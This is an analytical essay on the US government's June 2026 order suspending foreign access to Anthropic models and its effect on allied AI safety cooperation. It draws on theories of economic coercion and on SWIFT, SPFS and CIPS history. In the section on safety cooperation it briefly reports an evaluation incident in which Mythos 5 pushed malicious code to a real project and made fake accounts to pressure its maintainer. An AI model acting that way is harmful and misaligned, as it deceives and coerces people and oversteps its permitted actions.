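# Model access as a tool of coercion, and its effect on AI safety cooperation between allies

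## What model access is, who can withdraw it, and what safety cooperation depends on

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to bar all foreign nationals from its two newest and most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees, and did not exempt citizens of allied countries. The company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned from 1 July.

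Model access is the ability to use an AI model, usually through its developer's servers. Almost all developers of the most capable models are in two producer states, the United States and China. Dependent states, including American allies, rely on what those developers sell or publish. A dependent state can reduce that reliance with a domestic model, which the state or its firms train themselves or adapt from a published model, and run under their own control. The June 2026 directive gave allies a new reason to want one. It also raised a worry about AI safety, because allied governments share some of the work of checking dangerous models and may stop doing so if each relies on its own models.

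### How a developer switches a model off

A trained model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers that a computer combines with a user's text to produce an answer. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models on servers they control or rent, and sell the use of them through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. A bank's program, for example, sends text together with a key that identifies the bank's account. The server checks the key, runs the model and returns the output. The weights never leave the developer's servers, as *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out.

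Because every request must pass that check, the developer can cut off a customer by refusing the key. The customer's next request then fails, and whatever they have built on the model stops working. In June, such a cutoff took a few hours for a product that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Political scientists call the power to exclude others from a network a chokepoint effect, and the power to watch what passes through it a panopticon effect. Anthropic, for example, was keeping Fable 5 customers' data for thirty days to catch misuse.

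A developer can cut off access to one model or one account quite precisely. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* noted that Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker Anthropic model, stayed available throughout. Cutting off users by nationality is much harder, since a single company account may serve staff of many nationalities. As a result, the June directive was aimed at foreigners but also cut off American customers. Better identity checks would let a future directive target foreign users more precisely.

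Buying through a reseller gives customers little protection. They could also get Fable 5 from the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but all three are American companies under the same law. Microsoft has promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud operations in Europe, but a lawsuit takes much longer than a cutoff. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites the promise as an attempt at reassurance.

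The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone may download them and nobody can switch off the copies already downloaded. Users are still exposed in some ways. The developer may decline to publish the next version, users need chips to run the model, and those who rent it from a cloud company reach it through an API that the company can cut off. Open-weight models also lag in capability. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared models on cyber skills and found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured the gap at six to ten months. An ally that used open-weight models to protect itself from a cutoff would therefore be perhaps half a year behind in this one field, and the gap has been shrinking.

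### Export controls, sanctions and terms of service

People often confuse the instruments that can end model access, and the differences affect what an ally has to fear.

An export control applies to an item and requires the seller to hold a government licence before sending it abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers most of these controls for goods with both civilian and military uses. The controls cover software and technical knowledge as well as hardware. Under the "deemed export" rule, Rozenshtein explains, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The bureau can also impose a licence requirement on one company immediately by private letter, without public rulemaking. The department has sent these "is informed" letters fairly regularly over chip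 sales to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The June 2026 directive was a letter of this type, though lawyers dispute whether using a model remotely is an export.

After imposing a licensing requirement, a government can lift it for chosen users or models. On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" from the requirement for Mythos 5 but left the requirement for Fable 5 in place, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

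Sanctions forbid dealings with a person, bank, company or government that the authorities have named, largely regardless of what is for sale. Putting a French ministry or a German carmaker on a sanctions list would be an openly hostile act. An export control on a model can cut off both without naming either, and officials can describe it, perhaps sincerely, as a precaution about a product.

Terms of service are a contract between a company and its customers, and within the limits of contract law the company may refuse a customer, a country or a use for its own reasons. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity, before any government ordered it to restrict the model. But outsiders cannot always tell whether a company or a state made the decision. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*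 (2026) reported that in late June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small set of approved customers, after a request from the US government. When a government restricts access through a request, an ally left off the list has no order to challenge in court.

### Coercion and denial

Coercion means threatening or imposing a loss to make another party do something. If a government cuts off model access without making a demand, that is denial, because it only wants to keep the other side from having access.

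For allied governments, the June 2026 directive was denial rather than coercion, because Washington asked nothing of London or Paris in return for restoring the models. In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Reiners (2026) calls the order a kneejerk response to an alleged jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its safeguards). Reiners adds that a White House that wanted to coerce its allies would have less self-destructive ways to do it than shutting off its own most profitable companies.

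The treatment of Anthropic itself looks more like coercion. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration had first asked the company to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic disputed the grounds for the order, saying the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak and that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities.

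Nobody tried to coerce the allies, but I don't think it follows that they have nothing to react to. Reiners's own account of European politics doesn't support that conclusion either.

 

A government that loses access because of a quarrel between Washington and a Californian company cannot regain it by conceding, as a coerced government can, so its only protection is another supplier. Reiners thinks fears of losing access are overblown, but he finds that they still drive the European policy debate. He also finds that Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, asked Washington for guarantees of future access and did not get any.

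### What safety cooperation consists of

Safety cooperation has three parts: shared evaluations, incident reporting and common safety norms.

In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic ran a shared evaluation in which the US government, AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards to test them. Testing by an outside body before launch is called pre-release evaluation.

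The clearest example of incident reporting followed an accident in AISI's own cybersecurity tests. In July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI published an incident report and, in October, an analysis of why the model had behaved that way (AISI, 2026). Anthropic carried out a separate analysis.

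A common safety norm is a standard that several developers or governments agree to apply. One example is the scale for jailbreak severity that Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners after the June dispute. It scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find the technique. If the scale had existed on 12 June, the company and the government might at least have argued over a specific score. The drafters named so far are all American companies, so the norm is not yet shared between countries.

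Four public bodies do much of this work on the government side:

- AISI tests leading models before and after release and informs the UK and allied governments about their risks. AISI puts its funding at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100.
- CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluates models for national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.
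- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and may demand documents and conduct evaluations.
- ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has been testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra since September 2026.

CAISI is an awkward partner for foreign governments. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the June 2026 directive. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its duties guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

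Evaluators' work is the most exposed to a cutoff because they need the model itself. AISI can get models only with the developer's consent. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, the first time it had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The EU has a legal claim to access, enforceable since 2 August 2026, but this does not guarantee quick access. ENISA received Mythos 5 five months after Anthropic first announced Mythos, and the Commission has not said whether pressure led to the agreement, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI gave ENISA GPT-6 Astra within about a week of the model's release.

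Incident reporting depends more on candour than on access. Someone has to notice the accident, keep records and accept the embarrassment of reporting it to other countries. Norms depend on developers and governments seeing enough common interest to bind themselves to the same rule.

### The claim in three links

The argument that cutoffs damage AI safety runs as follows:

1. Cutoffs make allied governments and firms want domestic models.
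2. That wish becomes real substitution, with actual work moving off American models.
3. Substitution weakens safety cooperation.

All three links have to hold, so someone can find each one plausible and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion. If, for illustration, each link had a 70% chance of holding given the ones before it, the whole chain would have a chance of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%.

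Theories of economic coercion, the reactions of countries that lost access to financial networks, and allied officials' statements since June all bear on the first link. But officials can make statements without acting on them, and the wish for European independence is older than the directive. Reiners traces part of that wish to the controls on AI chips that both the Biden and Trump administrations imposed. The question is therefore how much the cutoff added to it.

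For the second link, the useful evidence is what allies spend, how much computing power they build, and which models their firms and ministries run. RUSI expected the cutoff to strengthen the push for sovereign and open-weight models but doubted that it would bring real independence. Singapore's national programme, one of RUSI's examples, builds on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. A country that does this is safe from an American cutoff but still depends on a foreign developer for the next version.

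Checking the third link requires a record of tests, incident reports and agreements from before and after countries switched models. A decline in cooperation would not be enough to show that switching caused it, because cooperation can also decline when no country has switched. AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 because an American company declined to share it, for reasons it did not make public, and Britain had not moved to a model of its own. Switching might even help cooperation in some cases, since a country with a capable model has something to offer in exchange for access to someone else's.

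No controlled experiment has tested any of these links, because nobody can cut off allies at random. The June 2026 directive is a poor substitute because Anthropic disabled the models for every customer in every country, which left no unaffected group for comparison. Other events around the same time also make its effects hard to isolate. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary early preview of new models for the US government, AISI's testing accident followed, and the EU's powers became enforceable in August. Researchers can compare the same country before and after, or compare heavily dependent countries with less dependent ones. They can also study older cases in which cutoffs lasted for years and payments data recorded who left.

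## What theories of economic coercion predict

Economists and political scientists studied why dependence gives one country power over another long before anyone sold access to AI models. Their theories don't deal with safety cooperation, but they bear on the first link of the argument, that cutoffs make dependent states want alternatives. They also bear to some extent on the second, because they predict how far a sensible government would go in using those alternatives.

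### Dependence and hubs

Much of this work goes back to the economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which examined how a state can use ordinary trade to gain power over other countries, with Nazi Germany as the main example. Trade benefits both partners, but ending it seldom hurts them equally. Suppose a small country sells half its exports to a large neighbour, and these make up 1% of the neighbour's imports. The neighbour can threaten to buy elsewhere, but the small country has no comparable threat. Hirschman called this leverage the influence effect.

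Hirschman also described a supply effect. A country can use trade to stockpile goods it may run short of and shift its purchases towards partners it trusts, so that others have less to threaten it with. Today's stockpiles of rare earths and the push for self-sufficiency in semiconductors are examples of this effect, according to a commentary on interest.co.nz.

Hirschman thought small countries should avoid doing too much of their trade with one great power, and he devised an index to measure how concentrated their trade was. In its modern form, the index squares each partner's share and adds up the results. A country that gets 80% of an import from one supplier and 20% from another scores 0.68, while one with five equal suppliers scores 0.20.

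*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) shifted the study of economic coercion from pairs of countries to networks. A country that loses one trading partner can turn to others, but a bank cut off from SWIFT, the cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks, loses its usual connection to nearly all other banks at once.

Such hubs can grow without anyone planning them. New members of a network tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, and many services are worth more to each user when others use them too. Firms at the centre also see more of the traffic and learn from it. Once a hub exists, a rival has to offer something better and persuade many users to move at about the same time. European and American banks built SWIFT in the 1970s partly because they feared having to rely on a system owned by one New York bank. By 2016, about 11,000 institutions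 in more than 200 countries were using it.

An older school of thought, represented by the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, argued that networks would develop several hubs and that the imbalances would shrink as others filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman reply that the large economic networks have instead become more centralised. They allow that this may change in the long run, so part of the disagreement is about timescale.

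A state can use a hub on its territory, according to Farrell and Newman, only if it has both jurisdiction over the hub and the laws and agencies to command the firms that run it. In finance, the United States had both. Farrell and Newman wrote in 2019 that it could also exploit the panopticon effect on the internet, because it had legal means to collect data from American companies. But it had no comparable means to make those companies cut others off, and successive administrations believed that an open internet served American interests. The June 2026 directive made an AI developer cut others off, which the two had thought Washington could not make internet companies do.

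In some markets, no country can cut others off on its own. Oil, for example, has many sellers and no single point of control. Where hubs are spread over several countries, their governments have to agree before they can shut anyone out.

Farrell and Newman also expect heavy use of these powers to provoke a reaction. States that have been targeted, or fear they will be, may withdraw from the network, try to use it against the stronger state, or build an alternative. Before the First World War, for example, Germany tried to develop wireless because Britain dominated the submarine telegraph cables. In their theory, states stay in a network as long as they gain more than they lose from it.

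That last claim is hard to test because it fits almost any outcome. If a state stays, one can conclude that the benefits were still larger, and if it leaves, that they no longer were. Farrell and Newman describe their two case studies as a plausibility probe and acknowledge that their argument gives no precise predictions of what rivals will do.

### Why allies give in more easily

Farrell and Newman write mostly about pressure on adversaries. An older theory is more useful for understanding pressure on allies. In 1990, United Nations sanctions cost Iraq about half its pre-war national product, but Saddam Hussein did not give up any of Kuwait. A year later, the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel over settlement building in the occupied territories. The dispute helped to bring down the Israeli government, and its successor agreed to a freeze, even though this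 sanction was weaker than those on Iraq and came from a single friendly country.

In *The Sanctions Paradox*, Drezner (1999) argues that allies concede more than adversaries because they expect less conflict in the future. A government that gives in loses whatever it concedes and may also weaken its position in the next dispute. Suppose a cutoff would do the target 10 units of harm (the figures are invented). An ally that expects few later disputes might put the future harm from conceding at 1, so it would accept any demand that does less than 9 units of immediate harm. An adversary expects the other side to exploit the precedent. If it puts the future harm at 6, it would accept only demands that do less than 4 units of immediate harm.

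The same expectation affects the country that makes the threat. It may accept losses to weaken an adversary it will face in later disputes. It gains little from weakening an ally, so Drezner expects it to try coercion only when the ally would lose a great deal and it would lose very little itself. Allies should therefore face coercion less often, and concede more when they do.

Drezner tested the theory statistically in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (1998) and reported strong support for it. He also thinks earlier researchers underrated coercion because they studied the most publicised cases, which usually involve adversaries.

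Drezner's predictions cover only threats tied to a political demand, so they do not apply directly to the June 2026 directive, which contained no demand on allies. They do apply to the demands allies might fear next. A government that knows it would probably give in to such a demand has a good reason to reduce its dependence before it faces one.

Coercing an ally could also change what the ally expects. If the target in the example comes to value the future damage at 6 rather than 1, the largest demand it will accept falls from 9 to 4, the same as for an adversary. A state that often coerces its allies would then reduce the trust that made coercion effective. Drezner's theory, though, treats expectations mainly as a starting point and focuses on the dispute itself, with much less on what the weaker side does in the years before it.

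### The coercion game

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) is about those preparations. The economists finished this version in March 2026, three months before the directive, and their main example is finance.

Their basic model has one dominant power, which they call the hegemon, and many identical smaller countries. Banks in each smaller country can use two payment services, a global one that the dominant power sells and a home alternative. The two are imperfect substitutes. The global service becomes more productive as more banks around the world use it, and the home service becomes more productive as more domestic banks use it. The model then has three stages:

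1. Every government sets taxes and subsidies on its own firms' use of each service. It cannot change them later.
2. The dominant power makes each foreign bank a take-it-or-leave-it offer: hand over a sum T and adjust your use of the two services as instructed, or lose the global service. The bank accepts or refuses.
3. Firms produce and people consume.

In the basic model T is money. In the general version, the dominant power can also want political concessions. A bank accepts the offer only if

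V − T ≥ V°

The inside option, V, is what the bank earns if it keeps the global service and does as instructed. The outside option, V°, is what it earns if it refuses and has only the home service. If V is 100 and V° is 70 (again, invented figures), the dominant power can demand at most 30, because the bank would refuse anything higher. It demands the full 30, since asking for less would mean collecting less than it could. That leaves the bank with 70, the same as it would have had without the global service.

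The dominant power's income is the gap between V and V°, so it tries to raise V and lower V°. It pushes foreign banks to use more of the global service, which raises V for everyone because the service improves with use. A benevolent world planner would do this too. But the dominant power also discourages use of the home services, which keeps them small and inefficient and lowers V°. If V rises to 105 and V° drops to 65, the dominant power can take 40. Clayton and colleagues call the result hyper-globalisation, because the world relies on the global service more than is efficient.

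A smaller country's government can foresee all this, and it moves first. Since the dominant power will take everything that V adds, the government cares only about V°, which depends on how good the home service is. Payments that go through the global service don't help the home service grow. The government's best policy is therefore to bar its banks from the global service altogether and subsidise the home one. If the home service then improves enough for the bank to earn 75, the bank is better off than under coercion, where it would have kept only 70 or 65. It earns less than 100, but the dominant power would never have let it keep that much.

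The best subsidy is ξ/(1+ξ) of the home service's price, where ξ measures how strongly the service improves with domestic use. With ξ = 0.25, for example, the government should pay 20%. The formula is the same whether or not there is a dominant power to fear, because the subsidy corrects for individual banks ignoring the benefit that their use brings to other banks at home. Only the bar on the foreign service is a response to coercion. A subsidy to a home industry after a cutoff is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the cutoff was the reason.

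Each government acts sensibly, but all of them end up worse off. Without coercion, banks would have used both services and earned 100. Now they earn 75, and the dominant power collects nothing because nobody depends on it. Each government also does not account for the harm it does to the others. When one country leaves the global service, the service becomes less useful to those that remain, so they have less to lose by leaving too. Clayton and colleagues call this a fragmentation doom loop.

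### Why the dominant power gains by limiting itself

The dominant power could avoid this outcome if it could promise in advance to take less. Suppose it commits to taking only 10% of V. A country that stays in the global network then keeps 90, more than the 75 it gets by leaving, and the dominant power collects 10 instead of nothing.

| Situation | The smaller country keeps | The dominant power takes |
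|---|---|---|
| No coercion | 100 | 0 |
| Coercion, and no country prepares | 65 | 40 |
| Coercion, and countries bar the global service | 75 | 0 |
| A binding promise to take only 10% | 90 | 10 |

The dominant power would prefer the outcome in the second row, but it can't get it if governments anticipate the coercion. A commitment to take 30% would be too weak, because the country would keep 70 and still prefer to leave. Clayton and colleagues prove that, in their basic model, a commitment to take a small enough share makes both the dominant power and the smaller countries better off than full separation does.

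They use this result to reinterpret institutions such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund, which economists often treat as the work of a hypothetical benevolent planner. In the model, a self-interested dominant power has good reason to set up rules, even rules that bind only itself, because others will then believe that depending on it is safe. Clayton and colleagues suggest that weaker commitment to such rules in Washington and Beijing may partly explain the recent surge in economic threats. By this logic, the access guarantees that Viola sought for the EU would have served America's interest as well as Europe's.

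The promise is hard to make credible because, once countries rely on the global service, the dominant power can gain by breaking its word and taking the full 30. The basic model assumes that a binding promise is possible but leaves out who would enforce it.

### Why the basic result is so extreme

No government has barred every service that a stronger state could withhold, and Clayton and colleagues describe full separation as an extreme outcome. The prediction depends mostly on a few assumptions.

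The most important assumption is that the dominant power takes the entire gap between V and V°. If it could take only half, a country in the example would keep 85 by staying, and barring the global service would no longer be worthwhile. Governments in the model are also certain that coercion will come, and they must choose their policies before they see whether it does.

The model also assumes that every country can run a home service that improves with use. If a country is too small or too poor to do that, its government can do little to change V°, and giving up the foreign service is a pure loss. Finally, the model assumes only one dominant power. A second one could offer its own service as a fallback, which would raise V° even without a home alternative. Clayton and colleagues leave competition between several dominant powers to later research.

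Their general model relaxes some of these assumptions by including many sectors and letting prices respond to what countries do. Each government weighs the cost of distorting its own economy against the improvement in its fallback, so its best policy differs by sector. Governments still have reason to move away from inputs that the dominant power controls, but they should concentrate on sectors that strongly affect the rest of the economy, such as those with large economies of scale.

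In the special case where prices are fixed and no firm's productivity depends on what other firms use, the government should do nothing, because each firm already chooses its own best fallback and the government cannot improve on it. The case for anti-coercion policy therefore rests on effects that individual firms ignore. A company deciding whether to buy from a foreign supplier considers its own risk, but not that its order might help a domestic supplier become good enough for everyone else.

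In the general model, the dominant power also does some good by coordinating countries on a shared service that they would use too little if left to themselves. This can benefit them even after the dominant power takes its share of the gains. Smaller countries may do better or worse with a dominant power than without one, depending on the model's parameters.

The model also assumes that the dominant power coerces other countries by making demands, but the June 2026 directive denied allied governments access without demanding anything from them. Clayton and colleagues do not work out that case, but the figures above allow a rough calculation. Suppose the dominant power never demands anything and cuts a country off from time to time. The country keeps the full 100 while it has access, since nobody takes the surplus, and gets 70 during a cutoff. If it bars the foreign service, it always gets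 75. Barring the service is therefore better only if the chance of a cutoff is above 83%.

At any lower risk, a country does better to keep using the foreign service and pay for a better fallback, much as a hospital stays on the electricity grid but keeps a generator. So if allies saw the June directive as denial and expected nothing beyond that, they would in theory have a reason to improve their fallback but little reason to separate. Separation would make sense only if they expected large demands.

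### How much leverage a small alternative removes

Insurance is more attractive when a small amount gives a lot of protection, and Clayton and colleagues argue that it often does. The clearest example is a bundle of similar inputs from different suppliers. The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how easily buyers can swap one supplier's version for another's. If ε = 3, a 1% rise in the relative price of one version cuts its relative sales by about 3%.

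In the standard model of such a bundle, its cost raised to the power 1 − ε is a sum with one term for each supplier, and each term is proportional to that supplier's share of spending. If a supplier with share s disappears, a fraction 1 − s of the sum remains. Reversing the power shows that the cost of the bundle is multiplied by

(1 − s)^(−1/(ε − 1))

With ε = 3, losing a supplier with a 95% share makes the bundle 4.5 times as expensive, compared with 2.6 times for an 85% share and 1.4 times for a 50% share. A buyer who moves ten percentage points of spending away from a supplier with a 95% share therefore cuts the extra cost of a cutoff by more than half. The same shift away from a supplier with a 50% share only lowers the multiplier from 1.4 to 1.3.

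Shifting those ten points also creates little new dependence on another supplier. If they go to a second supplier that already had the remaining 5%, losing that supplier would raise the cost by about 8%, compared with 3% before. Clayton and colleagues therefore conclude that countries could get much of the security they want with little fragmentation, by diversifying in the few sectors that a dominant power almost monopolises.

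Even a large number of alternatives gives little protection if they are poor substitutes, and ε measures how substitutable they are. With ε = 1.5, a supplier with only half the market could make the bundle four times as expensive by withdrawing, nearly as large an increase as the 95% supplier could cause with ε = 3.

Clayton and colleagues estimate this kind of power from trade and production data for 2019. For each country, they calculate how much profit its firms would lose if the United States or China cut them off, even after the firms found the best available replacements. They find that finance is an important source of American power, while nearly all of China's comes from manufactured goods. Finance matters even though most countries spend little on it, because the United States and its partners supply more than 80 or 90% of the foreign financial services that many countries buy,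 and good substitutes are scarce. The paper represents this scarcity with an elasticity of 1.78 for finance, compared with 6 for goods.

With those elasticities, if a country loses access to a bloc that supplies 90% of its foreign financial services, the foreign bundle becomes about 19 times as expensive. If the bloc supplies 80%, the bundle becomes about 8 times as expensive. For goods, the multipliers are 1.6 and 1.4. Clayton and colleagues infer that the American bloc would lose an enormous amount of power if a rival had a tenth of the market, and that a small or medium-sized country with access to that rival could withstand much of the pressure.

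That seems somewhat too strong, because a country can also fall back on its own banks, which the paper's full formula takes into account. Suppose a country spends 5% of its input budget on finance and buys a fifth of that abroad (both shares are assumptions). With the paper's other settings, a bloc that supplied 90% of the foreign part could cut the profits of the country's firms by about 13% by withdrawing it. If the bloc supplied 80%, the loss would be about 9%. The ten-point alternative therefore removes roughly a third of the bloc's leverage, which is a large effect for its size, but most of the leverage remains.

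The largest estimates also depend on allies. The American bloc in the calculation includes the euro area, Britain, Japan, South Korea and others, and the paper assumes that they all join the cutoff. The United States alone controls much less, so its power over a third country depends partly on their cooperation. The bloc's figures also don't measure how much leverage Washington has over the allies themselves. If some allies refused to take part, the same non-linearity would work against the United States, since the first few points of market share it lost would be the most valuable.

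### Speed, size and politics

Clayton and colleagues model events in order but do not specify how long they take. They have in mind a medium run, long enough for firms to change suppliers but too short for a country to build a new financial system, and they leave the time needed to build alternatives to future research. Their model therefore does not distinguish between a government that begins a domestic alternative the day after a cutoff and one that finishes it twenty years later. Farrell and Newman say only that networks resist change in the short to medium term. An observer in December 2026 could not use either theory to tell whether six months without much movement is a sign that allies are staying or too short a time to see them leave.

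The size of the response is almost as uncertain, because it depends on elasticities that Clayton and colleagues admit are notoriously hard to estimate. With their elasticity of 1.78 for finance, losing a bloc with 90% of the foreign supply would make that bundle 19 times as expensive. With an elasticity of 3, it would be about 3 times as expensive. The same threat can therefore look crippling or merely costly, depending on the estimate used. Model access has existed as a service for only a few years, so there is no long record of prices and purchases from which to estimate its elasticity.

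Politics is mostly missing from the model, in which each government pursues only the welfare of its consumers and faces no opposition. Real governments have to deal with firms that like the foreign service and don't want to pay for a worse one at home. Farrell and Newman expect a state's ability to resist coercion to depend partly on how independent it is of such interests. There may also be pressure in the other direction, since a domestic supplier that would lose in open competition can gain a lot from a scare about foreign dependence, whether or not the danger is real.

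The dominant power in the model is equally single-minded. It makes threats deliberately, knows how others will respond, and would keep a promise if it could bind itself to one. The June 2026 directive was not a calculated threat against allies, and a promise not to coerce them would not have prevented it.

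## What happened after financial networks were used for coercion

Theory does not settle how quickly countries build alternatives after losing access to a network, or how much they use them. The record of international payments is long enough to check both. Governments have been cutting banks off from payment networks since 2012, and SWIFT and several central banks publish how much money moves, in which currency and over which system.

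### How exclusion works

Suppose a Turkish importer owes an Indian exporter a million dollars. Both firms' banks keep their dollars in accounts at larger banks in New York, called correspondent banks. The Turkish bank tells its correspondent to pay. The correspondent takes the million out of the Turkish bank's account and sends it through an American payment system to the Indian bank's correspondent, which credits the Indian bank. This process is called dollar clearing, and it brings the payment under American law even though neither firm is American.

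SWIFT carries payment instructions between banks in a standard format that their computers can read. It does not hold or settle money, as Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada explain in *Financial Sanctions, SWIFT, and the Architecture of the International Payment System* (2023). Banks without SWIFT can still send instructions by email or encrypted telegram, but this is slow and cumbersome. To pay in dollars, they normally need a correspondent bank in New York.

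SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative and follows Belgian and EU law, while the New York banks follow American law. Washington can also pressure companies outside its jurisdiction with secondary sanctions, which threaten a foreign company with the loss of its American customers or banks if it deals with a sanctions target. A German manufacturer can then face an American penalty for a sale to Iran that involves neither the United States nor the dollar.

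### Iran and Russia

SWIFT tried for years to stay out of politics. In 2004 it refused to remove Myanmar's banks despite pressure from human rights groups. Iran was the first country it expelled, according to FDD (2015), a Washington think tank. American legislation in early 2012 threatened messaging services with sanctions if they served listed Iranian banks. SWIFT waited for European law to require a cutoff, and on 15 March the EU forbade it to serve a list of Iranian banks, including the central bank. The banks returned to SWIFT in 2016, after Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme.

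The second exclusion is more revealing about allies. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear deal and gave SWIFT six months to disconnect Iranian banks again or face sanctions itself. SWIFT, a European company, disconnected them against the wishes of European governments, citing the "stability and integrity of the wider global financial system". No European law required this, because the EU was still in the deal. The threat might also have been easy to ignore, since Atlantic Council analysts argued that sanctioning SWIFT would probably do more harm than good.

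Iran's most important workaround has been a way to get paid for its oil. Greene reports in *The Hormuz Conflict and the Limits of Renminbi Internationalization*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that Chinese buyers pay mainly in yuan, often through mid-sized Chinese banks, because American sanctions deter the large ones. Iran has kept selling oil this way, but it still wants dollars and euros, so firms linked to it convert some of the yuan into those currencies.

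Russia began building an alternative to SWIFT before it was cut off from the network. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the European Parliament urged member states to exclude the country from SWIFT. The resolution was not binding and SWIFT objected to it, but Russia's central bank started work on its own messaging system, SPFS, that same year. According to IESE Insight, a Spanish business school's publication, SPFS launched in 2017.

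By 2021 SPFS carried about a fifth of Russia's domestic transfers, and Cipriani and colleagues count more than 400 connected banks, most of them Russian or from former Soviet republics. On 12 March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, SWIFT disconnected seven Russian banks on EU orders, and three more in June. The number of countries with at least one institution on SPFS had grown from 12 to 52 by April 2022. Russia's central bank then stopped publishing users' names, so outsiders can no longer easily tell how much of this growth reflected real traffic.

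Russia had more success at home. After Visa and Mastercard stopped serving some Russian banks in 2014, Russia moved domestic card payments onto a national processing system and launched its own card, Mir. When both companies left in March 2022, the cards that Russian banks had already issued kept working in Russian shops, but not abroad. A government can order its own banks and shops to join a new network, but it can't order foreign banks to do so, and only one Chinese bank had joined SPFS when Cipriani and colleagues wrote.

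### China's payment system

China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System, or CIPS, is the only alternative that handles large volumes. It both carries messages and settles payments in yuan, so it performs some functions of both SWIFT and a clearing system. IESE Insight traces its origin to 2012, just after Iran's exclusion from SWIFT, and it opened in 2015. Cipriani and colleagues describe its purpose more broadly, as supporting the use of the yuan in trade and finance, which China would have wanted even without sanctions.

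CIPS handled about 80 trillion yuan in 2021. By 2024 the figure was about 175 trillion, according to *China's Building Blocks for an Alternative Monetary System* (García Herrero, 2026). The paper calls the disconnection of Russian banks in March 2022 the turning point. The timing fits, but the paper also gives a second reason for the yuan's rise. From 2022 Chinese interest rates fell while American and European rates rose, and the yuan became one of the cheapest currencies in Asia to borrow. Firms would have used it more for that reason alone, so we cannot tell from the totals how much of the growth came from the disconnection.

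Growth then slowed sharply before picking up again. 凤凰网's *CIPS前10个月交易182.8万亿元创新高，人民币国际化转向投资驱动* (2026) cites a Bloomberg calculation that CIPS processed 182.8 trillion yuan (about $27.4 trillion) from January to October 2026, more than in all of 2025. The 2025 total was therefore at most about 4% above the 2024 total. 金融界's *零售支付收缩、跨境结算走强，支付体系风向变了？* (2026) reports, from central bank data, that volume in the third quarter of 2026 reached 61.34 trillion yuan, 35% more than a year earlier.

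Some of the 2026 growth came from another conflict, the American attacks on Iran. CIPS averaged a record 920.5 billion yuan a day in March, which FXC Intelligence (2026) links to the attacks and to reported demand for yuan to pay for oil and for passage through the Strait of Hormuz. By May the average had dropped to 674 billion, only 5% above the previous year.

The third-quarter total came from only 2.49 million transactions, or fewer than 40,000 a working day, averaging about 25 million yuan each. SWIFT carried 37.7 million messages a day in 2020, about 45% of them for payments. One payment can need several messages, but that explains little of the gap. Much of the money is financial investment rather than trade. Goldman Sachs, cited by 凤凰网, put bond investment at 46% of all cross-border yuan transactions.

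CIPS still relies on SWIFT, the network it might replace, to carry the messages for a large proportion of its transactions, according to FXC Intelligence, so exclusion from SWIFT would disrupt part of its traffic. That reliance may be shrinking. The economists Benn Steil and Yuma Schuster, whose analysis Fair Observer summarises, argue that the yuan's share on SWIFT is falling partly because some banks now send their messages directly through CIPS.

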